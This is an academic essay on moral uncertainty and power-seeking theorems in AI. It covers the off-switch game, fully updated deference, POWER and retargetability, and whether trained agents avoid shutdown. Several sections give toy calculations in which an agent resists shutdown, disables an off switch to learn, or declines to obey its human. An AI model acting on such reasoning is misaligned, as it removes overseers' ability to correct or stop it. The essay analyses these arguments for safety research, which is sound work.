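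Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with a comparison. A government that wants to maximise total income after tax will do at least as well with a separate tax regime for each US state as with one regime for the whole country, because it can pick whatever works best in each state. In the proof, possible observations take the place of the states. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each possible observation, while an agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. The agent that looks could still choose that same act whatever it observed.

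Once the agent has kept its woodland, the theorem applies to its choice between y and z. A signal with q = 0.55 raises the value of that choice from 0.5 to 0.55. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent should turn down the buyer to get the signal. As Ahmed and Salow explain, "free" rules out losing opportunities as well as spending money or time, and an agent that turns down the buyer loses the opportunity to sell. If the buyer were willing to wait for the signal, waiting would be worth the larger of 0.6 and q, so the agent could not lose by waiting.

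The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Some alternative decision theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent without precise probabilities may also refuse it. And if an agent gives any probability at all to failing to conditionalise, maximising expected utility requires it to turn down information in some situations.

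Ahmed and Salow add a case in which evidence predictably misleads. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. You can tell where it points only to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, which is false. If the number is even, you become two-thirds confident that it is odd. Now suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or the same for a bet on even. You would buy neither before looking, but after looking you would buy the one that loses. You can work this out in advance, so you should prefer not to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute whether evidence works like this. But moral insight may be similarly inexact, since a person can find an argument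 moving without being able to tell exactly what it supports. If the woodland agent expects a signal that is right only 30% of the time, and knows that it will trust the signal anyway, continuing is worth 0.3 to it.

Economists have studied the value of open options by asking what an agent's choices between sets of options imply about its beliefs. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set now and one item from it later. They regard any set as at least as good as each of its subsets, and may like two sets combined better than either alone. Kreps proves that such a person chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a set is then the average, over possible future tastes, of how good its best member is, so it has the same form as POWER.

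In the woodland, if an agent will learn the truth, it values the set {y, z} at 1, and {y} and {z} at 0.5 each. If it won't, it values all three at 0.5. So if a morally uncertain agent gives something up to keep both y and z available, and wouldn't give it up for either one alone, it is acting as though it expects to change its mind.

### What counts as moral learning

For a morally uncertain agent, though, a change of mind raises the value of continuing only if it makes the agent more likely to be right. Suppose the woodland agent knows that by next year it will be certain of one of the two theories, but that a random fault in its memory will determine which. If it only wants to satisfy its future tastes, the set {y, z} is worth 1, because next year it will get whatever it then favours. But if it wants to do what is actually right, the set is worth 0.5, because its future conviction has no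 connection with the truth. The same is true if the conviction comes from indoctrination or gradual drift.

An agent that expects its views to get worse may even want to limit its future choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to agents that sometimes prefer commitment. A trustee who has good reasons for protecting the wood, but expects to be swayed by a persuasive developer, might reasonably prefer {z} to {y, z}.

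More time helps the agent only if it learns something useful about morality, and it is not obvious where that information would come from. Ordinary evidence helps with factual questions, such as how many patients the hospital would treat, but the two theories can agree on every such fact, and the wood looks the same whether or not nature has moral value. An observation should shift an agent's credence between two theories only if the agent thinks it is more likely on one than on the other, and most moral theories make no predictions about what the agent will observe. So an agent that expects evidence to settle which theory is right must believe that something it can observe is connected with moral truth. The obvious candidates are its own considered judgements and those of other people.

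The agent's own judgements can improve through reflection, for example when it notices that a theory has a consequence it can't accept. This never happens in Good's model, because an ideal agent has already worked out what follows from each theory. Real agents haven't done this, and Neth points out that conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so an AI agent will at best approximate it. Good's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the agents that stand to gain from reflection. They may still have good reason to expect reflection to help, but they have to estimate how reliable it will be, as with q in the example.

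*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways to model "value selection", its term for the process by which an agent updates its own values. In one, a single agent has a probability distribution over values and revises it as information comes in. In the other, each agent in a series uses the new information to determine its successor's values. The second model makes it easier to see why an agent might want to influence the outcome, since few agents would willingly hand over to a successor that will work against them. Maximising expected choiceworthiness with honest updating doesn't by itself create this motive, because the agent wants its later self to act on whichever theory is right. But if the value selection process can change what counts as right, information is no longer free in Good's sense. Neth gives the example of an AI assistant that changes its user's preferences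 to make them easier to satisfy.

### Learning from the person at the off switch

An AI system could also learn from people, in which case avoiding shutdown is no longer the obvious way to keep its options open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action of unknown utility U, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

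If the human allows the action exactly when U isn't negative, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the robot's other two moves is worth max(E[U], 0). These are the learner's and the non-learner's values again, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's four inventors. A robot, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the average utility is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

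This depends on a link between Alice's answer and what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human presses the switch at random, like a stroke of lightning, the robot never gains by waiting. They also analyse a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

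σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and when the human's decisions depend more closely on what is good for the human. It gains less when it has a strong view and expects to be overruled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

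Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick out which actions to propose. In their simulations, the system was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Exchangeable credences without learning are an extreme case of the same problem, since they leave an agent with no preference between any two policies.

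The game favours deference because the robot can learn about U only by letting the human use the switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, develops this possibility into a general objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the objection comes from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, and is aimed at the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley.

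The woodland numbers illustrate this. Let "stop" now mean that the agent allows people to shut it down and take over. They know which theory is right but are less capable than the agent, so they achieve 0.6 on that theory. If the agent can't learn, it can achieve only 0.5 by carrying on, so it accepts shutdown. But the agent can learn a lot by watching people who act on the right theory. If it expects to identify that theory with a probability above 0.6, it does better to resist shutdown, watch, and then act. The prospect of learning, which gave the agent a reason to keep its options open, here also removes its reason to defer.

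Arbital argues that building an agent that believes it can't learn from people would not prevent this. The agent defers only because it believes that what people do depends on which theory is right, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour. If it sees no such connection, it has no reason to defer. A learning agent will also reach a point where it can learn nothing more, and from then on it acts on the average of its remaining theories, as a non-learner does. Even an agent that can't learn may refuse to defer if it has a good compromise available. In Arbital's example, an AI unsure whether paperclips or staples have value would probably do better on average by filling half the universe with each than by deferring to people.

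How worrying this is depends on where the learning leads. Arbital grants that if designers knew how to specify an uncertain goal that would reliably settle on the right values, they could let the agent learn as fast as it liked. The danger is an agent whose theories are all wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that is unsure only about which colour of paperclip people would like best, and so will never consider making anything else, however much it learns.

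Neth shows that deference can also fail when people are the only source of information, because their answers may mislead. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's utility for Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. But she may mishear the question, deceive herself or have a reason to lie. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking and doing what she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking at once is better when ε exceeds about 1.2%. If Rob were more confident, an even smaller chance of error would make booking at once better.

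Rob satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem, so it can't expect to lose by listening to Alice. It refuses to defer because deferring also means doing what she says. With ε at 2%, asking and obeying is worth slightly less than 40, while asking and then making its own decision is worth exactly 40, since Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered. A morally uncertain agent that expects to learn from people can likewise have good reason to hear their objections before it acts but no reason to let them switch it off.

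## When most theories and the average theory disagree

The prospect of learning gives an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness a reason to keep its options open. An agent with the same credences and prospects may do the opposite if it combines its theories differently. How the agent combines them matters because the theorems use two measures, POWER and optimality probability, which can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

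### More power, but less often optimal

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where this happens. A decision about land illustrates its structure. This year an agent must either keep a meadow or clear it. If the agent keeps the meadow, it can clear it in a later year or keep it forever. If the agent clears the meadow, it must build either a school or a clinic there the following year, and the building is permanent.

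Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent is extremely patient.

- From the meadow the agent can still end up with a meadow, a school or a clinic. The best of three draws averages 3/4, so the meadow has POWER 3/4.
- From the cleared land it can end up only with a school or a clinic. The best of two draws averages 2/3, so the cleared land has POWER 2/3.
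- Each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best. Keeping the meadow is optimal only if the meadow is best, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise the agent should clear the land at once, because waiting wastes a year. So clearing is optimal with probability 2/3.

Keeping the meadow therefore leads to more POWER but is less likely to be optimal. The meadow's POWER includes the value of the school and the clinic because the agent can still reach both from there. But when the school or the clinic is best, clearing gets the agent there sooner, so those cases add to the optimality probability of clearing.

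The average favours keeping the meadow because more is at stake when the meadow is best. With γ = 0.99, when the school or the clinic is best, the agent loses about 0.37 units on average by keeping the meadow for one needless year. When the meadow is best, clearing it leaves the agent with second best for ever, a loss of about 25 units. Clearing is therefore slightly better under two-thirds of the reward functions, while keeping the meadow is much better under the other third. Turner and colleagues describe the contrast as one between a mean and something like a median.

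When two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, as in the example with left and right sides, both measures tend to favour the action that leads to the larger set. The land example is different because the school and the clinic both remain possible after either action.

### Which method follows which measure

If an agent's credences serve as the distribution over reward functions, the optimality probability of an action is the agent's credence that the action is right. My Favourite Option picks the action most likely to be right, so it picks the one with the highest optimality probability. In the land example, it clears the meadow even if the agent knows it will learn next year which theory is true.

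That result assumes that the options are this year's two actions. If the options are whole plans, keeping the meadow, building a school and building a clinic each have a 1/3 chance of being right, and My Favourite Option ranks them equally. So its ranking of irreversible steps can depend on how we divide the choices into options.

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness, and will learn the true theory on arrival, follows POWER instead. If an action leads to state s for certain, the definition of POWER makes its value to this agent

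γ E[r(s)] + (γ² / (1 − γ)) × POWER(s).

The first term is the expected reward of s, which POWER leaves out. It is the same for every state if the agent's credences are exchangeable. Even if they aren't, the second term matters far more when γ is near 1, unless the two POWER values are very close. At γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 0.99 and about 98. This agent keeps the meadow, but without learning it would be indifferent if its credences were exchangeable.

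My Favourite Theory tracks neither POWER nor optimality probability, because it uses a single reward function. Suppose the agent has credence 0.34 in a theory on which only meadows have value, 0.33 in one on which only schools do, and 0.33 in one on which only clinics do. It keeps the meadow. If 0.01 of credence moves from meadows to schools, it clears the land, although both measures have hardly changed. Still, the original theorems apply most directly to this method, because an onlooker can treat the favourite theory as the agent's reward function and change nothing else.

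My Favourite Option can be less cautious than maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the woodland example, it refuses to sell because selling is certain not to be best on the true theory, while an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness and can't learn does sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case with the same structure, due to the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can give her patient drug A, which will relieve a skin complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0. Jill should prescribe A, but the reasoning behind My Favourite Option would rule it out because it is certain not to be the best drug.

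In Jackson's case, recovery and death can be compared on one scale because they are outcomes for the same patient. The stakes under different moral theories may not share a scale, which makes it harder to argue against choosing what most theories favor.

### The scale that averaging needs

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a theory on which the smaller set of options is better by 1 unit, and 0.4 in a theory on which the larger set is better by k units. Maximising expected choiceworthiness favours the larger set only if 0.4k is greater than 0.6, so k must exceed 1.5. My Favourite Option chooses the smaller set whatever k is.

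So the verdict depends on how the two theories' units compare, as with utils and micro-utils. Changing one theory's units affects both POWER and the average, but not optimality probability, because the same actions stay optimal on each theory. Turner and colleagues can ignore this because a distribution over reward functions already puts all the rewards on one scale, while moral theories don't come with a common scale.

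*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives an example from population ethics. Average utilitarianism implies that it is wrong to halve average wellbeing to quadruple the population, while total utilitarianism implies that it is wrong not to. But neither theory indicates which wrong is worse. Several philosophers think such comparisons are never or almost never possible. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) therefore defends averaging only for theories that are comparable.

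One response is to construct a common scale from the spread of each theory's scores. Range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart proposed, treats the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. Variance normalisation, which variance voting uses, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean.

With only two options, both methods make the gap between them the same size for every theory. The choice then no longer depends on k, and the agent picks the option with more credence behind it. So averaging normalised scores can give the same answer as a majority vote.

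With more options, the two methods can disagree. Suppose there are ten plans, four on the smaller side of a fork and six on the larger. The first theory, with credence 0.6, assigns a value of 1 to each plan on the smaller side and 0 to the rest. The second, with credence 0.4, assigns 3 to one plan on the larger side and 0 to the rest. The table compares the credence-weighted advantage of each side's best plan.

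| Scale | Smaller side | Larger side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers as given (k = 3) | 0.60 | 1.20 | Larger |
| Range normalisation | 0.60 | 0.40 | Smaller |
| Variance normalisation | 1.22 | 1.33 | Larger |

If k were 1 instead of 3, the first row would favour the smaller side by 0.60 to 0.40, and the other two rows would stay the same. Range normalisation overturns the verdict when k is 3, and variance normalisation overturns it when k is 1.

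Variance normalisation helps the second theory because that theory singles out one plan in ten. Most of its scores are identical, so their standard deviation is small compared with the one gap between them, and dividing by it makes that gap large. The same effect can favour shutting down over staying switched on. Suppose one plan in ten is to shut down. The agent has credence 0.4 in a theory that values only shutdown, and 0.6 in a theory that values six of the other nine plans equally and nothing else. The sums are the same as before, but variance normalisation now favours shutting down, by 1.33 to 1.22, while range normalisation favours carrying on, by 0.60 to 0.40. In many models shutdown is a single state while survival leads to many, so a theory that favours shutdown will often have this advantage.

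MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer variance normalisation. They formalise the idea that every theory should have an equal say in two ways, and only variance normalisation follows from reasonable axioms under both. They also reject "narrow" versions of all these methods, which rescale the theories separately for each decision, because those versions recommend cyclical choices.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/3 in each of three theories. The first ranks stopping above y and y above z, the second ranks y above z and z above stopping, and the third ranks z above stopping and stopping above y. When offered any two options, the agent chooses the one that two of the three theories prefer. It therefore prefers stopping to y, y to z, and z to stopping, so whether it accepts shutdown depends on which alternative is available.

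The "broad" versions avoid this by fixing one scale for all decisions. They average each theory's range or variance over every set of options the agent might face, weighted by the agent's prior probability of facing each set. Ecoffet and Lehman needed a similar scale for agents that make a series of choices, and found that earlier work hadn't specified what to take the variance over. They average it over the states the agent encounters under its policy. An agent that shuts down early encounters different states from one that carries on, so the exchange rate between its theories may depend partly on the choice that the rate is meant to guide.

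Variance normalisation doesn't escape trouble over time either. The problem with sequences of choices that Gustafsson found in My Favourite Theory affects it too.

### Retargetability

These methods give different answers in the same case, so a separate proof for each would be tedious. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption that the agent chooses optimally with a more general condition on how its choices respond when someone changes its goal.

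Let p(X | θ) be the probability that an agent chooses an outcome in the set X when its parameters are θ. The parameters could be a utility function or anything else that directs the choice. The agent's way of deciding is retargetable from A to B if a single relabelling of outcomes turns every θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

The theorem is that if a way of deciding is retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least as many versions of θ favour B as favour A. The proof pairs each version that favours A with its own version that favours B, as in the exchange of left and right. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a stronger form. If n relabellings each turn every version that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of them ever produce the same version in this way, then at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A.

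They illustrate this with three outcomes in Pac-Man: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises utility chooses the ghost in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four.

A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold, say 3. Two of the three outcomes then qualify. If the ghost has utility 0, which happens in two of the six orders, the satisficer always chooses a fruit. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit qualify, so it chooses each with probability 1/2. Death is therefore never more likely than survival, and in two orders it is less likely.

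Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for several other agents. Some are more likely to choose better outcomes but don't always do so. Others pick the best of a few random draws, or draw at random from the top fraction of the outcomes. The result even holds for agents that minimise utility. All these agents base their choices only on each option's expected utility, so if the cherry and the ghost swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Since a larger set is at least as likely to be chosen as any set inside it, the tendency towards the larger set follows.

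Choosing an outcome at random is different from choosing actions at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. An agent that picks a final outcome at random will usually need to survive to reach it, but one that picks each action at random may soon die.

The condition can fail in at least two ways. An agent isn't retargetable if it always chooses the ghost, whatever its parameters, or if it is too incompetent to reach other outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one well-known learning algorithm never gets out of the first room under any of the reward functions Turner and Tadepalli consider, so changing which items earn points can't make it leave.

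### From one goal to several theories

Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss moral uncertainty, but their argument needs little change to cover it. Let θ now consist of all the agent's theories and its credence in each. To relabel θ, we swap the same outcomes in every theory at once and leave the credences unchanged. For example, if we swap the wood and the hospital, we do so in both theory 1 and theory 2.

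A method of combining theories is neutral if its choices don't depend on how the outcomes are labelled. If we relabel the outcomes in every theory, and relabel the options to match, each option keeps the same chance of being chosen under its new label. Suppose that B contains a copy of A, and that the swap of outcomes that produces this copy leaves the agent's full set of options unchanged.

1. Take a θ for which the method is more likely to choose from A than from B.
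2. Make the exchange in every theory. By neutrality, the copy of A now has the chance that A had before. The copy lies inside B, so B has at least that chance.
3. A now has the chance that its copy had before. This was no more than B's old chance, which was lower than A's.
4. So the method is now more likely to choose from B than from A.

Every neutral method is therefore retargetable from the smaller set to the larger, so the theorem applies. For agents that maximise expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale and don't learn, the result also follows directly from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about expected utility, because relabelling every theory in the same way relabels their weighted sum in that way too.

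My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory are neutral if their tie-breaking doesn't depend on labels. The narrow forms of range and variance normalisation are also neutral, because shuffling a theory's scores among the same options changes neither their range nor their variance. The broad forms are neutral only if the agent's prior probabilities of facing different sets of options also stay the same under the exchange. A rule to shut down, or to ask a human, whenever the theories disagree is not neutral, because it treats one outcome as special. Many informal proposals for safe behaviour under moral uncertainty are rules of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

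The woodland agent illustrates the result. Without learning, its average scores are 0.6 for stopping and 0.5 for each of the later options, y and z. Joint relabelling produces three different versions of its moral views. Swapping only y and z just changes which theory has which name, because the credences are equal. The table lists the scores for stopping, y and z, in that order.

| Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Without learning | Learning before the later choice | Most likely to be right |
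|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1, 0 | 0.6, 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | Stop | Continue (1 against 0.6) | Continue |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | Continue, then y | Continue (0.8 against 0.5) | Tie |
| 0, 1, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | Continue, then z | Continue (0.8 against 0.5) | Tie |

The actual agent, in the first row, stops, but two of the three versions continue. The stronger form of the theorem requires this ratio because the set {y, z} contains two copies of stopping. With 99 later outcomes instead of two, at least 99 versions would continue for each one that stopped.

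An agent that doesn't learn continues in two of the three versions, in both cases to reach the compromise that scores 0.6 on both theories rather than to keep a choice open. It continues more often than it stops only because continuing leads to more of the positions where the best compromise could be. An agent that learns continues in all three versions, and in each it gains from having both later options.

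The count also requires real copies, and having more options isn't enough. Suppose there are again three outcomes, but after continuing the agent can choose only between two gambles. One gives y with probability 0.7 and z with probability 0.3, and the other reverses the odds. Let two of the outcomes have an average score of 1 and the third 0. If stopping scores 1, the better gamble has an expected score of only 0.7, so the agent stops. This happens in two of the three ways to assign these scores, even though continuing offers two options and stopping only one, because the gambles aren't copies of a certain outcome.

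An observer can use the result if they know that an agent combines its theories in a neutral way but know nothing about which outcomes those theories favour. If the observer thinks the three versions in the table are equally likely, they should give probability 2/3 to the non-learner continuing. The same reasoning applies to a morally uncertain agent that satisfices or makes random errors, provided its errors don't depend on the labels.

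An observer who knows the agent's theories and credences doesn't need the count, since they can do the sum and see that the agent stops. Partial knowledge can also change what an observer should expect. Selling the woodland scores 0.6 on both theories because it is a compromise that isn't terrible on either. If shutdown is usually a middling outcome like this, neither the best nor the worst on most theories, the first row describes more real agents than the other two. An observer who believed this might well expect a non-learner to stop, however many relabelled versions of it would carry on.

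## Credences that favour some outcomes over others

As the fork showed, the number of relabelled versions guides an observer's forecast or an agent's own choice only if those versions are about equally likely. Two of Thorstad's objections challenge this. The first, the Dreamland case, concerns which states to count as different. The second is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would have done if someone had rearranged them.

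### Dreamland and morally distinct outcomes

The reply to Dreamland was that a sophisticated agent would value all its harmless states equally. A small calculation shows how much depends on this.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states, the agent can move between any two of them or stay where it is, and every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each Dreamland state then has POWER 0.9, against 0.67 for R₁, because the agent can spend its future in the best of the nine. Now suppose the agent thinks the number of sheep it has counted makes no moral difference, so that on each theory a single draw fixes the reward of all nine states. POWER in Dreamland falls to 0.5, the same as for Off. Each state, taken alone, still has the same average reward and the same range. But the agent's credences are no longer exchangeable, because the rewards of the Dreamland states must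 now equal one another but need not equal the reward of R₁.

States can also merge outside Dreamland. If every moral theory ranks rooms R₁ and R₂ equally, R₁ also has POWER 0.5. For a morally uncertain agent, outcomes should count as separate options only if its theories might rank them differently.

Thorstad thinks the reply abandons the counting argument. That seems too strong, since a defender could count Dreamland as one outcome and still count a clinic, a school and a wood as three. But the defender would then need to know which differences matter according to the agent's theories, which a map of the environment doesn't show. Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow's work, that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a worrying sense without assuming something substantial about what those agents want.

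### Values the agent might have had

Thorstad calls the second objection the "motivational inertness" of relabelling. To answer it, a defender has to show that an agent with shutdown-seeking values was merely lucky to have them.

Thorstad answers with an example about people. You can help an old lady across the street, which you value at 1, or rob her, which you value at −100. If the numbers were swapped, you would consider robbing her mildly good and helping her terrible. Thorstad doesn't think you could easily have had those values, given different parents, genes and upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Yet adding these crimes to the list hardly raises the chance that you would have become a criminal.

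Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent that prefers shutdown to outcomes that gravely harm humanity. It could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. If the theorems describe what happens when nobody uses any judgement, they show at most that designers should use some. Many of the theorems also concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. In the 2026 version, Thorstad reports telling GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent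 computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is better evidence of understanding than of motivation. A system can know why something is wrong, and say so in conversation, without giving that much weight when it acts. Thorstad holds that anyone who predicts such a gap between understanding and action has to argue for it. That is a fair objection to the theorems, but it doesn't show that the gap is small.

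The old-lady example concerns someone with one set of values. A morally uncertain agent has several, and a relabelled version of one of its theories may be another of its theories. For example, a very patient agent might have credence 1 − q in the shutdown-seeking values Thorstad describes (3 for Off, 2 for each of L₁ and L₂, 1 for each of R₁ and R₂, and 0 elsewhere) and credence q in the same values with Off and R₁ swapped. If it can't learn which is right, its prospects per step are

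Off: 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q,

left: 2,

R₁: (1 − q) + 3q = 1 + 2q.

The agent shuts down if q is below one half and goes right if q is above it. The swapped theory affects this decision in proportion to the agent's credence in it. But those values have 1,680 different versions, and the agent has credence in only two, so the other 1,678 don't affect its decision. The objection therefore still applies to a morally uncertain agent, except where the agent itself takes a relabelled theory seriously.

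### Two grave harms and a shutdown option

An agent's own credences can depart far from the count, as a case with four outcomes shows. An AI system can shut down, or it can carry on and then help someone, rob them or kill them. It has credence 0.5 in theory A, which ranks helping highest, and 0.5 in theory B, which holds that people do best when machines leave them alone.

| Outcome | Theory A | Theory B |
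|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 0 |
| Shut down | 0 | 1 |
| Rob | −100 | −100 |
| Kill | −500 | −500 |

An observer who treats all 24 ways of assigning theory A's four numbers as equally likely has a credence of one in four that shutdown is best. The agent's credence that shutdown is best is one half. With 96 more crimes on the list, the observer's credence would fall to one in a hundred, but the agent's would still be one half.

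The theorem remains true here. If we relabel both theories together, we get 12 different versions of the agent's moral views. Carrying on is more likely to be right in six of them, and the other six, including the agent's actual views, are ties. If the agent becomes slightly more confident in theory B, there are 24 versions, of which 18 favour carrying on and six, now including the agent's own, favour shutdown.

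The harms also affect the value of keeping options open. The next table compares this agent with one that spreads its credence evenly over all 24 versions of theory A. Both agents will learn which theory is right after deciding to carry on but before choosing what to do.

| Credences | Shut down | Carry on, learn, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Half in theory A, half in theory B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal shares in all 24 versions | −149.75 | 0.75 |

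The second agent has a very strong reason to stay switched on. It thinks there is a one-in-four chance that shutdown is as bad as killing is on theory A, and with three options left after learning the truth, it can always avoid the worst. The first agent knows in advance that it will help, whichever theory is right, so neither learning the truth nor being able to rob or kill is worth anything to it. An option that is worse than another available option on every theory adds nothing to the value of staying switched on.

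This bears on how much power such an agent would want. The claim that AI threatens humanity by seeking power requires, as Thorstad puts it, that agents be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A preference for keeping options open is not enough to show this. If most of what an agent gains from that much power is the ability to do things that all its theories condemn, it will value the gain little. But power also makes more good things possible, and the theories' agreement about what is wrong doesn't limit how many of those the agent might want to do.

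### What agreement about harms leaves open

One reply from defenders of the theorems is that Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. The theorem still holds in that case, but a forecast based on it may not.

The other reply is more promising. Even if every credible theory condemns robbery and murder, the theories may disagree symmetrically about everything else. Suppose that after carrying on, the AI system could build a clinic, build a school, protect a wood or commit either crime. It has credence 0.25 in each of four theories. Each theory gives 1 to a different one of four outcomes (shutdown, clinic, school and wood), gives 0 to the other three, and condemns the crimes as before. Swapping any two of these four outcomes leaves the agent's credences unchanged. Carrying on is right with probability 0.75. An agent that will learn in time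 which theory is true values carrying on at 0.75 and shutdown at 0.25, while an agent that won't learn is indifferent between shutdown and each of the three projects. Since every theory condemns the crimes, they don't affect these values, and the earlier results hold for the other four outcomes.

So the agent's credences need to be symmetric only among the serious candidates for the best outcome. This condition is much weaker than full exchangeability, but it requires shutdown to be one of those candidates, treated the same as each of the projects. It's hard to see why an agent's credences would treat shutdown that way. Building a clinic and building a school are both ways of doing good, whereas shutting down leaves others to do whatever good can be done.

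The asymmetry can work in either direction. As in the woodland, an agent that can't learn will stop if shutdown is a good enough compromise. But if shutdown is worth 0 on every theory, and the agent splits its credence equally between theories that favour the clinic, the school and the wood, carrying on is certain to be right. Carrying on is worth 1 to an agent that will learn and a third to one that won't. This agent avoids shutdown more reliably than the count suggests. Thorstad's objection therefore removes a reason to expect shutdown avoidance in general, without giving a reason to expect the opposite.

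### Where an AI's credences would come from

If credences needn't be symmetrical, it matters where they come from. A designer might write them in. The robot in *Accounting for Context* begins with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the view that some acts are duties or are forbidden whatever their consequences. It then adjusts these figures to its surroundings, and in one room it ends up strongly favouring deontology. Nothing in this procedure tends to make the credences symmetrical, because the designer picks theories for their content and ties the adjustments to features of particular places.

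More often, an AI system's values come from training. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) made an early attempt in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent some goal, though not necessarily the one its designers rewarded. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the training data, and an agent that had learned the second goal ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

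Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can reach no state that it visited in training. They call a state recurrent if the agent has some policy that is sure to bring it back there. Their proof relies on swapping rewards:

1. Suppose shutting down is optimal for some goal in the set. The agent visits the shutdown state once, but it can visit a recurrent state many times. If it is patient enough for those discounted visits to add up to more than one, the shutdown state must have the higher reward.
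2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward more than once by carrying on, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swapped goal fits the training data just as well and also belongs to the set.
4. Each recurrent state of this kind yields a different swapped goal. If there are n of them, at least n goals avoid shutdown for every goal that favours it.

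So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine suitable recurrent states, that is at least nine in ten. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that shutdown avoidance is likely if we also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set of compatible goals.

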